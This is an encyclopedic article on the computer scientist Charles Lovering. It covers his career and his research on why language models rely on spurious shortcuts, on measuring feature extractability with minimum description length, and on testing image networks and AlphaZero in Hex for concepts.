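# Charles Lovering: career and research on what neural networks learn

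## Education, collaborators and jobs

Charles Lovering is a computer scientist who studies what neural networks learn. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the program's outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so a network can do well on a test while its makers are unsure what rule it follows. Lovering completed his PhD at Brown University in 2023 and has since worked as a research scientist at Kensho Technologies. According to his homepage, he focused more on the internals of networks during his PhD and focuses more on their behavior at Kensho.

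The homepage is brief about everything earlier. The fullest source for those years is an older CV, which he wrote while still a student.

### Worcester Polytechnic Institute

Lovering's CV lists undergraduate research at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), in Massachusetts, from 2016 to 2018 and master's research there from 2017 to 2018. These are research dates, so they don't give the year of either degree.

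Lovering's undergraduate research was on time series, sequences of measurements over time such as a stock price or a heartbeat. Finding the series in a large collection that most resembles a given one is hard, because two series can have the same shape but run at different speeds. A standard method, dynamic time warping, stretches and squeezes the time axis until two series line up as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. Lovering and Cuong Nguyen presented INSIGHT, an interactive system for exploring time series, at an undergraduate research conference at MIT in 2016. With Rodica Neamtu, Ramoza Ahsan, Elke Rundensteiner, Gabor Sarkozy and others, he later co-wrote a 2018 conference paper that generalized dynamic time warping and a 2020 journal article on matching series under several warped distances.

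Lovering moved into language research during his master's, before his doctorate at Brown. With his thesis advisor, Jacob Whitehill, he built machine-learning models to find the evidence for claims in academic papers, and in 2018 the two presented a poster on the work, "Why did they cite that?" He lists both the project and his doctorate under "Natural Language Understanding".

### Internships

Most of his student jobs fell within the WPI years. The CV lists seven short positions:

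| When | Where | Role | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | Imagitas | Software engineering intern | Wrote deployment scripts, improved a test framework |
| Summer 2016 | Silicon Labs | Software engineering intern | Built a tool to test the security of Thread, a networking protocol |
| Summer 2017 | Google | Software engineering intern | Added automatic naming of customer entities to the DoubleClick advertising platform |
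| Fall 2017 | Microsoft | Research intern | Worked on telling statements phrased as fact from statements phrased as opinion |
| Summer 2018 | Google | Software engineering intern | Built data pipelines and a clustering method for ad targeting |
| Summer 2021 | O'Reilly Publishing | Technical reviewer | No details given |
| Summer 2022 | Microsoft | Research data scientist intern | Replicated Imagen and built a demonstration website for analyzing it |

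Only the two Microsoft internships were closely related to his research. He did the first as he turned to studying language at WPI. The second came late in his PhD and concerned Imagen, Google's system for generating images from written descriptions. A year later, he and his doctoral advisor, Ellie Pavlick, studied a different image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2023) examines why it can draw some relations between objects but fails at others made of the same parts. The CV gives no findings from the internship, so how much it influenced the study is a guess.

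### The puzzle in Pavlick's group

Lovering began at Brown in 2018, when Pavlick was also new there. That October, the student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald (2018), introduced her as a new computer science professor. As a graduate student, she had helped build a database of 100 million English phrases, each paired with an expression of equivalent meaning. She received her PhD from the University of Pennsylvania in 2017 and is now an associate professor, according to *Ellie Pavlick*, a profile by the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign on Brown's website. On her own page, Pavlick writes that her Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab aims to work out how language "works" and to build models that understand it the way people do. The lab also compares how humans and machines do the same things.

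By 2019 Pavlick had co-written two papers on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The two papers' results were hard to reconcile.

Developers trained models like BERT in two stages. In pre-training, the network learned from a large general dataset. BERT, for example, was trained to fill in missing words across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, developers trained the network further on a smaller set of examples for one task. A common task was natural language inference, in which the network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis has to be true whenever the premise is.

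One of the two papers, *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), studied the network's internal workings using probing classifiers, or probes. To make a probe, a researcher runs sentences through a network and records its activations, the numbers it computes before producing an answer. The researcher then trains a small separate model to predict some property of the sentence from those numbers alone. If the small model succeeds on new sentences, the activations must carry information about the property.

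Semantic role is one such property. In "the lawyer followed the judge", the lawyer is the agent, who follows, and the judge is the patient, who is followed. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) cite the probing study for the finding that probes can recover semantic roles from BERT with over 90% accuracy. A network with that information should easily distinguish this event from the one described by "the judge followed the lawyer".

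Yet fine-tuned BERT treated the first sentence as entailing the second. The other paper, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), showed this with a behavioral test, also called a challenge set, which is a collection of inputs that a network can answer correctly only if it uses a particular feature or concept. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that networks were passing inference tests by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

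To test whether networks relied on the word-overlap shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. Their test set, HANS, covers word overlap and two narrower versions of the same shortcut, with 10,000 examples for each version. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the examples and the wrong answer in the rest. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, so that a network could not reject a hypothesis just because it was odd, such as "the book read the student". They also used only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the training data.

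They then ran four networks that had all scored well on the ordinary test. Where the true answer was "entailment", the networks were almost always right. Where it was not, accuracy fell below 10% in most cases, against 50% for guessing. BERT did better than the others on word overlap as a whole, and it reached 39% on one kind of sentence, in which the premise joins two people with "and". On sentences that swap subject and object it scored 0%. (The pair with "followed" is the 2021 paper's illustration. In the original a judge calls a lawyer.)

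Word overlap is a spurious feature: it often accompanies the correct label in the training data but does not determine it. The target feature, which determines the label, is whether the meaning of the first sentence (the premise) guarantees the second (the hypothesis). In MNLI, the dataset they used for fine-tuning, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that supported the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradicted it, so a network relying on overlap would be right about nine times in ten. Even the contradicting examples were weak evidence against the shortcut, because 133 of them had a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A network could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation while still relying on overlap elsewhere.

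So BERT seemed to have the information it needed but not use it. One possible explanation is that the probes show less than they appear to. A probe can show that information is present in a network's activations, but the network may not use that information. A high score also has to be compared with a baseline, because the words alone give away part of the answer. Tenney and colleagues found that on semantic tasks, the models they tested did only modestly better than a baseline that didn't use context. This makes the 90% figure less impressive, but it doesn't resolve the puzzle. McCoy and colleagues pointed to separate work in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires at least telling a subject from an object.

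A network may learn the worse of two available features because of its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer one rule over another when the training data fit both, or nearly fit both. McCoy and colleagues saw signs of this bias in SPINN, a network that receives each sentence together with a diagram of its grammar. SPINN did markedly better on tests of the two narrower shortcuts than two networks without such diagrams, although all three were trained on the same data. They attributed much of BERT's failure to its training set, and found that adding HANS-like examples to it made the failures less severe. Lovering's first papers on language models examined how many such examples a network needs and why some features need more than others.

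### Collaborators at Brown and beyond

Rohan Jha began working on the question as an undergraduate at Brown, where he studied computer science and mathematics and Pavlick advised him. His 2019–2020 thesis was titled "Data augmentation and the role of hardness for feature learning in NLP" (natural language processing). He used synthetic data to look for the point at which a network switches from learning a simple rule plus a list of exceptions to learning the more complex rule that generalizes. Lovering was involved by 2019, when he, Jha and Pavlick presented a poster on whether adversarial counterexamples help generalization, and the three wrote a preprint on data augmentation in 2020. On his page of past work, Jha mentions a paper, then in progress, that would extend the work to natural language and the best models of the day. This description matches the 2021 paper on inductive biases.

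Tal Linzen joined them for that 2021 paper. He was in the cognitive science department at Johns Hopkins University when he wrote the HANS study with McCoy and Pavlick, and had since moved to the linguistics department and the Center for Data Science at New York University. Linzen and Pavlick, two of the 2021 paper's four authors, had thus also written the study that raised the problem. Lovering and his colleagues thank Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown, in the acknowledgements for suggestions on how to present the findings.

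Littman became a co-author the following year, when Lovering extended probes and behavioral tests from language to AlphaZero, a game-playing system that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Lovering, Jessica Zosa Forde, Pavlick and Littman wrote a workshop paper in 2022. George Konidaris joined them for the longer version, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022), which examines what AlphaZero had learned about the board game Hex. All five gave Brown's computer science department as their address. Lovering and Forde contributed equally, but the author list does not otherwise show who did what. In the same year, Lovering and Pavlick published a set of tests for whether image networks hold concepts.

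Two other papers date from Lovering's years at Brown. In *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) reported that simulated agents trained in only one conversational role, speaking or listening, could learn the other by playing both sides of a guessing game with themselves. The transfer was nearly perfect for simple shapes, but on a dataset of real-world concepts, one type of agent trained as a listener scored only around 50% as a speaker. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), which describes an open language model with 176 billion parameters, lists Lovering, Forde and Pavlick under "Evaluation and Interpretability", among hundreds of contributors.

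### Kensho, and gaps in the record

Lovering's address on the paper on image generators was still at Brown in June 2023. According to his homepage, he finished his PhD and started at Kensho that year, but it doesn't give the months. Kensho grew out of Harvard and MIT in 2013 and now develops AI for S&P Global, the financial data company. Kensho's research page lists him as "Charlie", a member of the research and development team. His listed interests are what and how language models learn, and language model alignment (roughly, training models to behave as their users intend) for conversation and code. Chris Tanner, who created and leads the lab, also earned his PhD at Brown and teaches at MIT.

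Lovering's co-authors changed with his job. His author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, lists one paper from 2022, with Pavlick, and none from 2023. The four papers from 2024 and 2025 all have Tanner, Michael Krumdick, Viet Dac Lai and Varshini Reddy as co-authors, but not Pavlick. Three deal with questions about business and finance, and the fourth with the probabilities that language models assign to words in numeric contexts.

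Some of Lovering's own pages are out of date. The older CV still describes him as "pursuing" the doctorate, and an older version of his homepage lists him as a PhD student. That version also lists talks he gave at Google in 2020 and at the trading firm Jane Street in 2022. The current homepage shows that he has finished the degree, but neither it nor the CV gives his dissertation title or committee members, so it is unclear which of the Brown papers went into the dissertation. In June 2026 the homepage still listed Kensho as his employer.

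## When a language model relies on the wrong feature

An obvious way to correct a shortcut like BERT's reliance on word overlap is to create training examples on which the shortcut fails, a form of data augmentation. These examples should train the network to rely less on word overlap, but they may not train it to identify who did what to whom. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick studied this problem in their 2020 preprint.

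### Counterexamples in toy tasks

They built toy tasks in which a network reads a sequence of numbers and answers yes or no. Each task had a "weak" feature, which often gave the right answer, and a "strong" one, which always did. (These are the spurious and target features of the later paper.) Some strong features were easy to detect, such as whether the sequence contains a 1, and others were harder, such as whether any number appears twice in a row. The three then varied the number of training examples with only the weak feature and the number with only the strong one. In practice, augmentation mostly adds examples with only the weak feature.

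Augmentation often increased the network's error before reducing it. In the adjacent-duplicate task, when the training data had almost no strong-only examples, adding weak-only examples did not change the error on strong-only test cases, however many were added. When strong-only examples made up around 1% of the data, adding weak-only examples could make the network worse. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick suspected that such a network has learned something beyond the weak feature but has too little data to learn the strong one. It may rely on whatever else works in training, such as particular pairs of neighboring numbers. A developer who tests only on the kind of counterexample that was added would miss this problem and overestimate the improvement.

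The preprint has two versions, and the second is more cautious. The title changed from a question about when augmentation helps to one about whether it helps. The first version concluded that counterexamples make a network drop the weak feature but are unlikely to make it rely on the strong one in general. The second presents this idea as a hypothesis with "partial support". In both versions, augmentation was less effective when the strong feature was much harder to extract than the weak one.

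### Four kinds of example

In the 2021 paper, Lovering and colleagues turned to pre-trained language models. They wanted to predict how much evidence against a shortcut a model needs before it uses the right feature. They assumed a yes-or-no task with one target feature, *t*, and one spurious feature, *s*, so each example falls into one of four groups.

In one of their tasks, the network judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular:

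| Group | Target | Spurious | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | yes | yes | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | Grammatical |
| neither | no | no | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. | Ungrammatical |
| s-only | no | yes | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. | Ungrammatical |
| t-only | yes | no | The piano teachers of the lawyers wound the handyman. | Grammatical |

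(The first three sentences are from the paper. The fourth completes the pattern.)

If the training data contain only "both" and "neither" examples, the two features predict the labels equally well, and which one the network uses depends on its inductive bias. An s-only example distinguishes them, because the spurious feature predicts the wrong label for it. The s-only rate is the share of training examples that are s-only. The s-only error is the share of s-only test examples that the trained network gets wrong, so a network that relies entirely on the spurious feature has an error of 1.

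A network that answers yes only when *both* features are present makes no mistakes on "both", "neither" or s-only examples, however many it is given. It fails only on t-only examples, which Lovering and colleagues deliberately left out of training because practical attempts to remove a shortcut usually add evidence against the spurious feature. So a low s-only error shows that a network no longer answers yes based on the spurious feature alone, but the network may still answer no when only the target feature is present.

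### Measuring how easy a feature is to extract

Lovering and colleagues expected the outcome to depend on the s-only rate and on how easily the network could extract each feature. A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how easy a feature is to extract. For example, a probe might detect almost perfectly both whether a sentence contains the word "dog" and whether "dog" is the subject of "run", yet need far more training for the latter. They therefore used minimum description length (MDL), which accounts for both accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov had introduced MDL to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

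The idea is that two people have the same sentences, but only one of them knows which sentences have the feature. She has to send the other the yes-or-no labels in as few bits as possible. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the data into blocks of increasing size. Lovering and colleagues started with blocks of 0.1% of the data and went up to 25%.
2. Count one bit per label for the first block, because there is no trained classifier yet.
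3. Train a classifier on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability *p*, that label costs −log₂ *p* bits.
4. Repeat for the remaining blocks and add up the costs.

If the classifier gave a correct label a probability of 0.99, that label adds about 0.01 bits to the total length. A probability of 0.5 adds one bit, and 0.01 adds about 6.6 bits. A feature that the classifier learns early and well therefore has a short total length.

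Lovering and colleagues measured MDL(*s*) by training a classifier to tell s-only examples from "neither" examples. The matching test for the target feature would compare t-only with "neither", but t-only sentences can be impossible to write. A word like "ever" needs a trigger such as "no" somewhere before it, so every correct sentence contains a word the network could simply memorize. For language, they compared "both" with s-only instead. They could try both methods on number sequences, and the features came out in the same order of difficulty each time.

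The relative extractability of the target feature is MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*). Above 1, the target feature is the easier one; below 1, the shortcut is.

Probing usually trains only the probe, but Lovering and colleagues let training adjust the whole network. Their MDL therefore measures how quickly fine-tuning learns a feature on its own, and they used it to predict which of two competing features fine-tuning would learn. The predictions are useful, but they are weaker evidence about what ordinary probes reveal.

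### A test on number sequences

For a clean first test, they used sequences of ten numbers, drawn from 50,000 possible symbols. The network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. It started with 200,000 training sequences, half "both" and half "neither", and Lovering and colleagues then replaced between 0% and 50% of these with s-only sequences. The spurious feature was always the presence of the symbol 2. They tried four target features:

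| Target feature | MDL(*s*), thousand bits | MDL(*t*), thousand bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| Begins with a duplicate | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Has an adjacent duplicate | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

Finding a 1 is about as easy as finding a 2. When the target was "contains a 1", the network reached zero error at an s-only rate of 0.001, or 200 counterexamples among 200,000 sequences. "First number equals last" is much harder because the network has to retain the first number until the end and compare it with the last. With this target, the network kept failing even when a large part of the training data contradicted the shortcut.

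The order of the ratios is more reliable than their exact values. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a classifier would take 200,000 bits, but the last feature took almost 400,000. Lovering and colleagues traced this to classifiers that overfit the small early blocks and then predicted the next ones badly. Three of the four ratios are close to zero, so the experiment mostly compares one easy target with three very hard ones. In a revised version of the paper, Lovering and colleagues write that more features with a wider spread would have made the result more solid.

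### Tests on grammar

The main experiments asked pre-trained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Lovering and colleagues generated the sentences from templates covering three phenomena:

- **Subject-verb agreement:** "the girls are playing", but not "the girls is playing".
- **Negative polarity items**, words such as "ever" that need a suitable context: "no girl ever played", but not "a girl ever played".
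- **Filler-gap dependencies**, in which a verb can lack its object if a word like "what" stands in for it: "I know what you recognized", but not "I know that you recognized".

They paired each phenomenon with spurious features such as sentence length, tense or the presence of particular words, which gave 20 pairs of features. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, so the lowest nonzero s-only rate, 0.1%, was about two counterexamples. They tested four pre-trained models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and an LSTM that used GloVe, an older set of word representations that gives each word the same numbers in every sentence.

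The same type of shortcut could be easier or harder than the target, depending on the task. In one agreement task, BERT's MDL was 12 bits for a shortcut based on particular opening words and 150 bits for agreement, a ratio of 0.08. In one filler-gap task with a word-based shortcut, the MDL was 297 bits for the shortcut and 223 bits for the target, a ratio of 1.33.

Two versions of the paper are in circulation, both marked as the ICLR 2021 conference paper, and they use different measures to summarize the results. In the earlier version, Lovering and colleagues correlate the ratio with the least evidence a model needs, which is the lowest s-only rate at which its F-score on the test set exceeds 0.99. (The F-score combines two kinds of accuracy, and 1 is perfect.) In the version revised after peer review, they correlate the ratio with the average F-score across all s-only rates, and give new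 figures for least evidence in an appendix. They also use the average F-score in the write-up on Lovering's website.

All the figures are Spearman rank correlations, which run from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when the two match:

| Model | Least evidence needed, earlier text | Least evidence needed, revised text | Average F-score, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.79 | 0.79 |
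| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.71 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.55 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.29 | 0.73 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | −0.48 | 0.14 |

The signs differ because a model should need less evidence but score higher when the target is easier. BERT and RoBERTa show a strong relationship on either measure. GPT-2's result depends heavily on the measure, since its 0.73 is statistically significant but its −0.29 is not. The GloVe model learned only 11 of the 20 pairs, and for most of those it needed an s-only rate of 0.5, which left little variation to explain.

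When the target was clearly easier than the shortcut, the pre-trained models learned the right rule without any counterexamples. Relative extractability usually predicted behavior better than the MDL of either feature alone. For T5, however, the target's difficulty alone correlated more strongly with average F-score (−0.91) than relative extractability did (0.57). T5 also needed more counterexamples than BERT, though this may reflect how the researchers fine-tuned it.

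### What the authors concluded

These results suggest why BERT relies on word overlap even though a probe can recover who followed whom. Word overlap may be so much easier to extract that BERT never learns to use the roles during fine-tuning. Lovering and colleagues conclude that one feature may "hide" another. Developers generally expect fine-tuning to teach a model the features a task needs, but it may not do so if a feature isn't extractable enough after pre-training. The researchers also propose a stricter standard for probing, under which a model sufficiently encodes a feature only if the feature is as available as surface properties of the text, such as which words appear.

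Lovering and his coauthors state that they have not shown that a feature's extractability causes a model to use it. They say a model "uses" a feature only in the sense that its predictions are consistent with that feature. Something else about a pair of features could affect both the MDL ratio and which feature the model uses. They suggest testing this by making a feature more extractable before fine-tuning, for instance by first training the model to parse sentences, and checking whether the model then needs fewer counterexamples.

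The evidence is also narrower than the number of pairs might suggest, because all 20 come from three grammatical phenomena and share templates. The language tests had no t-only sentences because these were so hard to write. The tests therefore could not detect a model that had learned to require both features.

### Criticism of probing and another definition

The 2021 paper treats extractability as a measure of a model's inductive bias. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues argued in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2022) that measuring inductive bias should be the whole purpose of probing. They were responding to a long-running complaint that ordinary probing leads to paradoxical results. One problem is that a probe's score depends on how complex the probe is. Because of the same concern, *SocioProbe* (2022), a study of what language models learn about social groups, reports MDL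 alongside ordinary probe scores.

Immer and colleagues used Bayesian model evidence instead. This is the probability that a type of probe assigns to the full set of correct labels, averaged over the parameter values it could have before training. A very flexible probe gains no automatic advantage, because it spreads its probability over many possible labelings. For each representation, they took the highest evidence achieved by any probe in a chosen family.

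The two approaches are mathematically close, since the negative logarithm of the evidence is a description length. But Immer and colleagues ask how well a representation suits one task, while Lovering and colleagues ask which of two features a model will come to rely on during fine-tuning. Using the evidence measure, Immer and colleagues found that fastText, an older method for representing words, has a better inductive bias than BERT on some tasks. So pre-training on context doesn't make every useful property easier to learn.

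Both measures reduce a bias to a number. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) criticizes the evidence measure for this, because one number can't help researchers choose between competing explanations of how the bias arises. The objection applies equally to the MDL ratio.

Probes can also learn shortcuts. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how models process diagrams, researchers trained a probe to report the color of a node labeled A. On image patches that contained colored nodes, it reached 100% accuracy by reading off the color without checking whether the node was A. The researchers had to add diagrams without node A to the training data to stop this. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes trained to predict a writer's proficiency in a language. The probes lost accuracy on texts from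 other collections, apparently because they had learned cues such as topic and language. The MDL measure has the same weakness. If "both" and s-only sentences differ in some unintended way, a classifier can exploit the difference, which makes the target look easier than it is.

### Tests on other models and kinds of training

The closest follow-up uses reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for the text it generates instead of learning from labeled answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues kept the MDL ratio and trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The reward favored a positive continuation if the prompt contained the target feature and a negative one if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word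 "review" before the rating.

With no counterexamples in training, the model earned more reward on s-only and t-only prompts when the target was relatively easy to extract. Targets that were harder to extract needed more counterexamples. To earn a high reward on s-only prompts, GPT-2 needed an s-only rate of 0.01 in one task, 0.05 in the rating task and 0.5 in a task that involved counting spaces.

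Unlike the 2021 language experiments, this study could test t-only prompts, with mixed results. More counterexamples helped in the rating task, but in most of the others they didn't lead the model to the right rule. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to treat the groups it saw in training separately, without learning how to handle t-only prompts. This fits the preprint's early finding that a network can stop using a shortcut without starting to use the intended feature. Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which the model failed on "neither" prompts, and GPT-2 was already old by 2023.

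*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests part of the claim on newer models. It examines the amount of misleading evidence but doesn't measure extractability. In one instruction-following task, the researchers trained three Llama models on pairs of better and worse answers. Raising the level of spurious correlation in the data from 10% to 90% lowered average accuracy only from 0.401 to 0.371.

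*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that language models learn the easiest available feature first, and that training error then falls even if they haven't learned deeper features. The method identifies examples with easy features by how quickly the error on them drops, then repeats or rephrases the difficult examples so that the model learns both at a more even pace. This improved performance on held-out data. Unlike the counterexamples in the 2020 preprint, the added examples don't have to contradict a known shortcut.

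*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) provides the strongest recent support. Mehri and Schütze took relations that a model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some of the places without explaining the rule, then tested whether it applied the labels to others, for example by answering "crab" for Munich after learning "crab" for Paris.

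Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a simple linear probe could read the original answers from the model's activations. Across 70 relations, the probe's score correlated with success on the new places at 0.87 to 0.92 within each of eleven models, which ranged from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for four other factors, including how well the model could recall the original facts. A model could therefore recall a fact but fail to build on it. But they did not test a target feature against a spurious one, so their result doesn't show whether relative extractability predicts which of two rules a newer model will adopt.

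## Testing networks for concepts in images and in the game of Hex

Lovering's two studies from 2022, on image networks and on AlphaZero, test whether a model has anything like a concept, a reusable unit that keeps its identity across contexts. Someone who knows what an oval is, for example, can spot one in a row of shapes or in a ring, and can use the idea to learn a new word for "smooth ovals in a row". The 2021 experiments could show only which of two features a model's answers followed.

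He again used probes and behavioral tests, but scored the probes by accuracy instead of description length. In the image study, he and Pavlick also removed a concept from a network's activations and checked whether the network's answers changed.

### Four tests based on Fodor's theory

Philosophers and psychologists don't agree on what a concept is. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) uses the criteria of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking works by combining symbols. In a 1998 book, Fodor listed five conditions: concepts act as causes and effects in the mind, they apply to things in the world, they combine into thoughts and other concepts, people learn many of them, and different people can share them. In earlier work, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could implement a system of symbols, but they didn't explain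 how to tell whether one did.

Lovering and Pavlick borrowed the unit test from software engineering, a small check that one part of a program meets its specification. They left out learning, since few people doubt that networks learn, and turned the other conditions into four tests. They used simple synthetic images in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combines one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (smooth or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, is horizontal, oval and smooth.

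| Test | What it requires for "dax" |
|---|---|
| Grounded | The network answers "dax" when the shapes are horizontal, oval and smooth, whatever their size or position |
| Token of type | A probe that learned "horizontal" from daxes also detects it among rectangles or fuzzy shapes |
| Modular | Removing layout from the representation of a dax leaves "oval" and "smooth" detectable |
| Causal | After that removal, the network can't tell a dax from a "slup", which differs only in layout |

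They tested five encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. One was pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and two came from CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions. The other two started from random values and were trained only on the new images, 1,000 per class. A linear classifier on top of each encoder predicted the class, and separate linear probes detected individual concepts.

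For the grounding test, Lovering and Pavlick rendered the same scene in every combination of layout, shape and outline, so that two images could differ in one concept and match in everything else. The networks named about 98% of the images correctly. (People found the task harder. In a test with 150 participants, the majority answer was right 63% of the time, and fuzzy outlines caused many of the mistakes.)

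Misleading colors made the test harder. When 99% of the daxes in training were red, and every other class had its own usual color, the pre-trained networks still got about 75% right on images without that pattern, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Even when color matched class in every training image, they classified by shape about half the time. The networks without pre-training did worse. Lovering and Pavlick concluded that pre-training had created an inductive bias for shape over color, although they didn't use the 2021 paper's method to measure the relative extractability of the two. They also noted that a drop in accuracy isn't evidence that a network lacks symbols, because a program that explicitly uses symbols could learn the same misleading statistics.

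Results on the next two tests depended on how varied the probe's training data were. A probe that had seen each layout in only one class recognized it in unfamiliar classes around 75% of the time. A probe trained on 15 of the 18 classes did better on the remaining three. Removing one concept mostly left the others readable, as the modularity test requires, but with the narrower training data, removing "vertical" sometimes also damaged "oval". Fodor's theory doesn't specify how much experience a learner should need, so it is hard to say whether this is a failure.

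### Why every network failed the causal test

Lovering and Pavlick removed concepts using iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to separate, for example, the three layouts, and finds a direction in activation space that the classifier depends on. If *w* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, each representation *x* becomes *x* − (*w*·*x*)*w*, so all images have the same value along that direction. The procedure can be repeated with a new classifier, but the main results are from the first round, which removes the most prominent direction.

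If a network used parts to identify classes, its accuracy on layout should then have dropped to about a third, the same as guessing. It stayed far above that in all five networks. More rounds lowered it, but also lowered accuracy on the concepts that should have been preserved.

The researchers could find and remove a representation of "horizontal" in each encoder's output, and the classifier that named the classes could work without it. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may have a symbol for "oval and horizontal" in addition to its symbols for "oval" and "horizontal". Whether that would satisfy Fodor depends on whether having the compound symbol also means having its parts.

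The removal method may also be at fault. The classifier that predicted the classes was linear, so the layout information it still used must have been in directions that the first round left untouched. The method also worked only on the encoder's final output. A network might combine "oval" and "horizontal" into "dax" several layers earlier, and removing those concepts from the final output would then be too late. Lovering and Pavlick say that their tests evaluate the whole system, including the removal tool, and that they can't tell which part failed.

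They looked for signs that the networks combined the parts earlier. The parts became readable at earlier layers than the class did, and the overall error rates were close to those expected if the network computed the class from its parts. But for most networks, the errors on individual images didn't match until the last layer. If a probe misclassified a particular oval as a rectangle, the class prediction at that layer often didn't contain the corresponding error. This is weak evidence against a causal link, since a probe and a classifier that both predict at random will disagree anyway.

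### Nine concepts in Hex

A board game allows a stricter behavioral test because its rules determine whether a move was right. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and a player wins by connecting opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. There are no captures or draws. Lovering and colleagues studied the strongest of the AlphaZero agents from 2021 by a researcher named Jones. The agent played on a 9×9 board and, as black, won 92% of its games against MoHex, another Hex program.

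AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a policy, which scores the possible moves, and a value, which estimates who will win. The search uses both to explore continuations. The agent learns by playing itself, and training adjusts the policy to match the moves the search ranked highest.

From the strategy literature on Hex, Lovering and colleagues took nine concepts:

- **Interior patterns:** the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span, which give a player more than one way to connect pieces. In a bridge, for example, two pieces share two empty neighboring cells, so if the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.
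- **Edge patterns**, which guarantee a connection from a single cell to an edge of the board.
- **Ladder patterns:** the bottleneck, which favors the defender in a running fight along an edge, and the escape, which lets the attacker break through.
- **Negative concepts:** dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and captured cells, which a player can make dead. Neither is worth a move.

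They called a pattern short-term if using it was enough to win at once, and long-term otherwise. The workshop version of the study had the title *Where, When & Which Concepts Does AlphaZero Learn?*

For the probes, they generated boards with and without each concept and trained linear classifiers on the network's activations. A probe might succeed by learning the pattern from raw cell positions, so as a control they moved every cell to a random location, using the same rearrangement for all boards. The scrambled boards contain the same information but mean nothing in Hex. The score for a concept is the probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on scrambled ones.

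For the behavioral tests, the researchers placed a pattern somewhere on the board, connected the pieces to the edges, and added other pieces to make the position legal. The opponent then attacked the pattern. AlphaZero won if it gave the reply the concept calls for, and lost otherwise. Dead and captured cells don't involve a forced win, so for these the researchers let AlphaZero play on against itself and checked whether it filled any.

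The probes scored well above the control. They detected long-term concepts best in the middle of the eight-layer network and short-term concepts best in the final layers. AlphaZero began to pass the behavioral tests about halfway through training.

The agent's behavior improved before probe accuracy did, and the agent with its search began passing the tests before the policy did alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept first and the network learns it later, as it is trained to match the search. The two ladder patterns were exceptions. Probes could detect them early, perhaps because they occur along the edges and take fewer forms.

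The order is clear, but "discovers" may overstate the search's role. The search used only 64 nodes per move, fewer than the 81 cells of an empty board, so it depended on the network to suggest which moves were worth exploring. This reading also fits another of their measures, in which the score of the correct move rose well above the average before the agent reliably chose it. The network may have encoded something useful early on that a linear probe couldn't yet detect.

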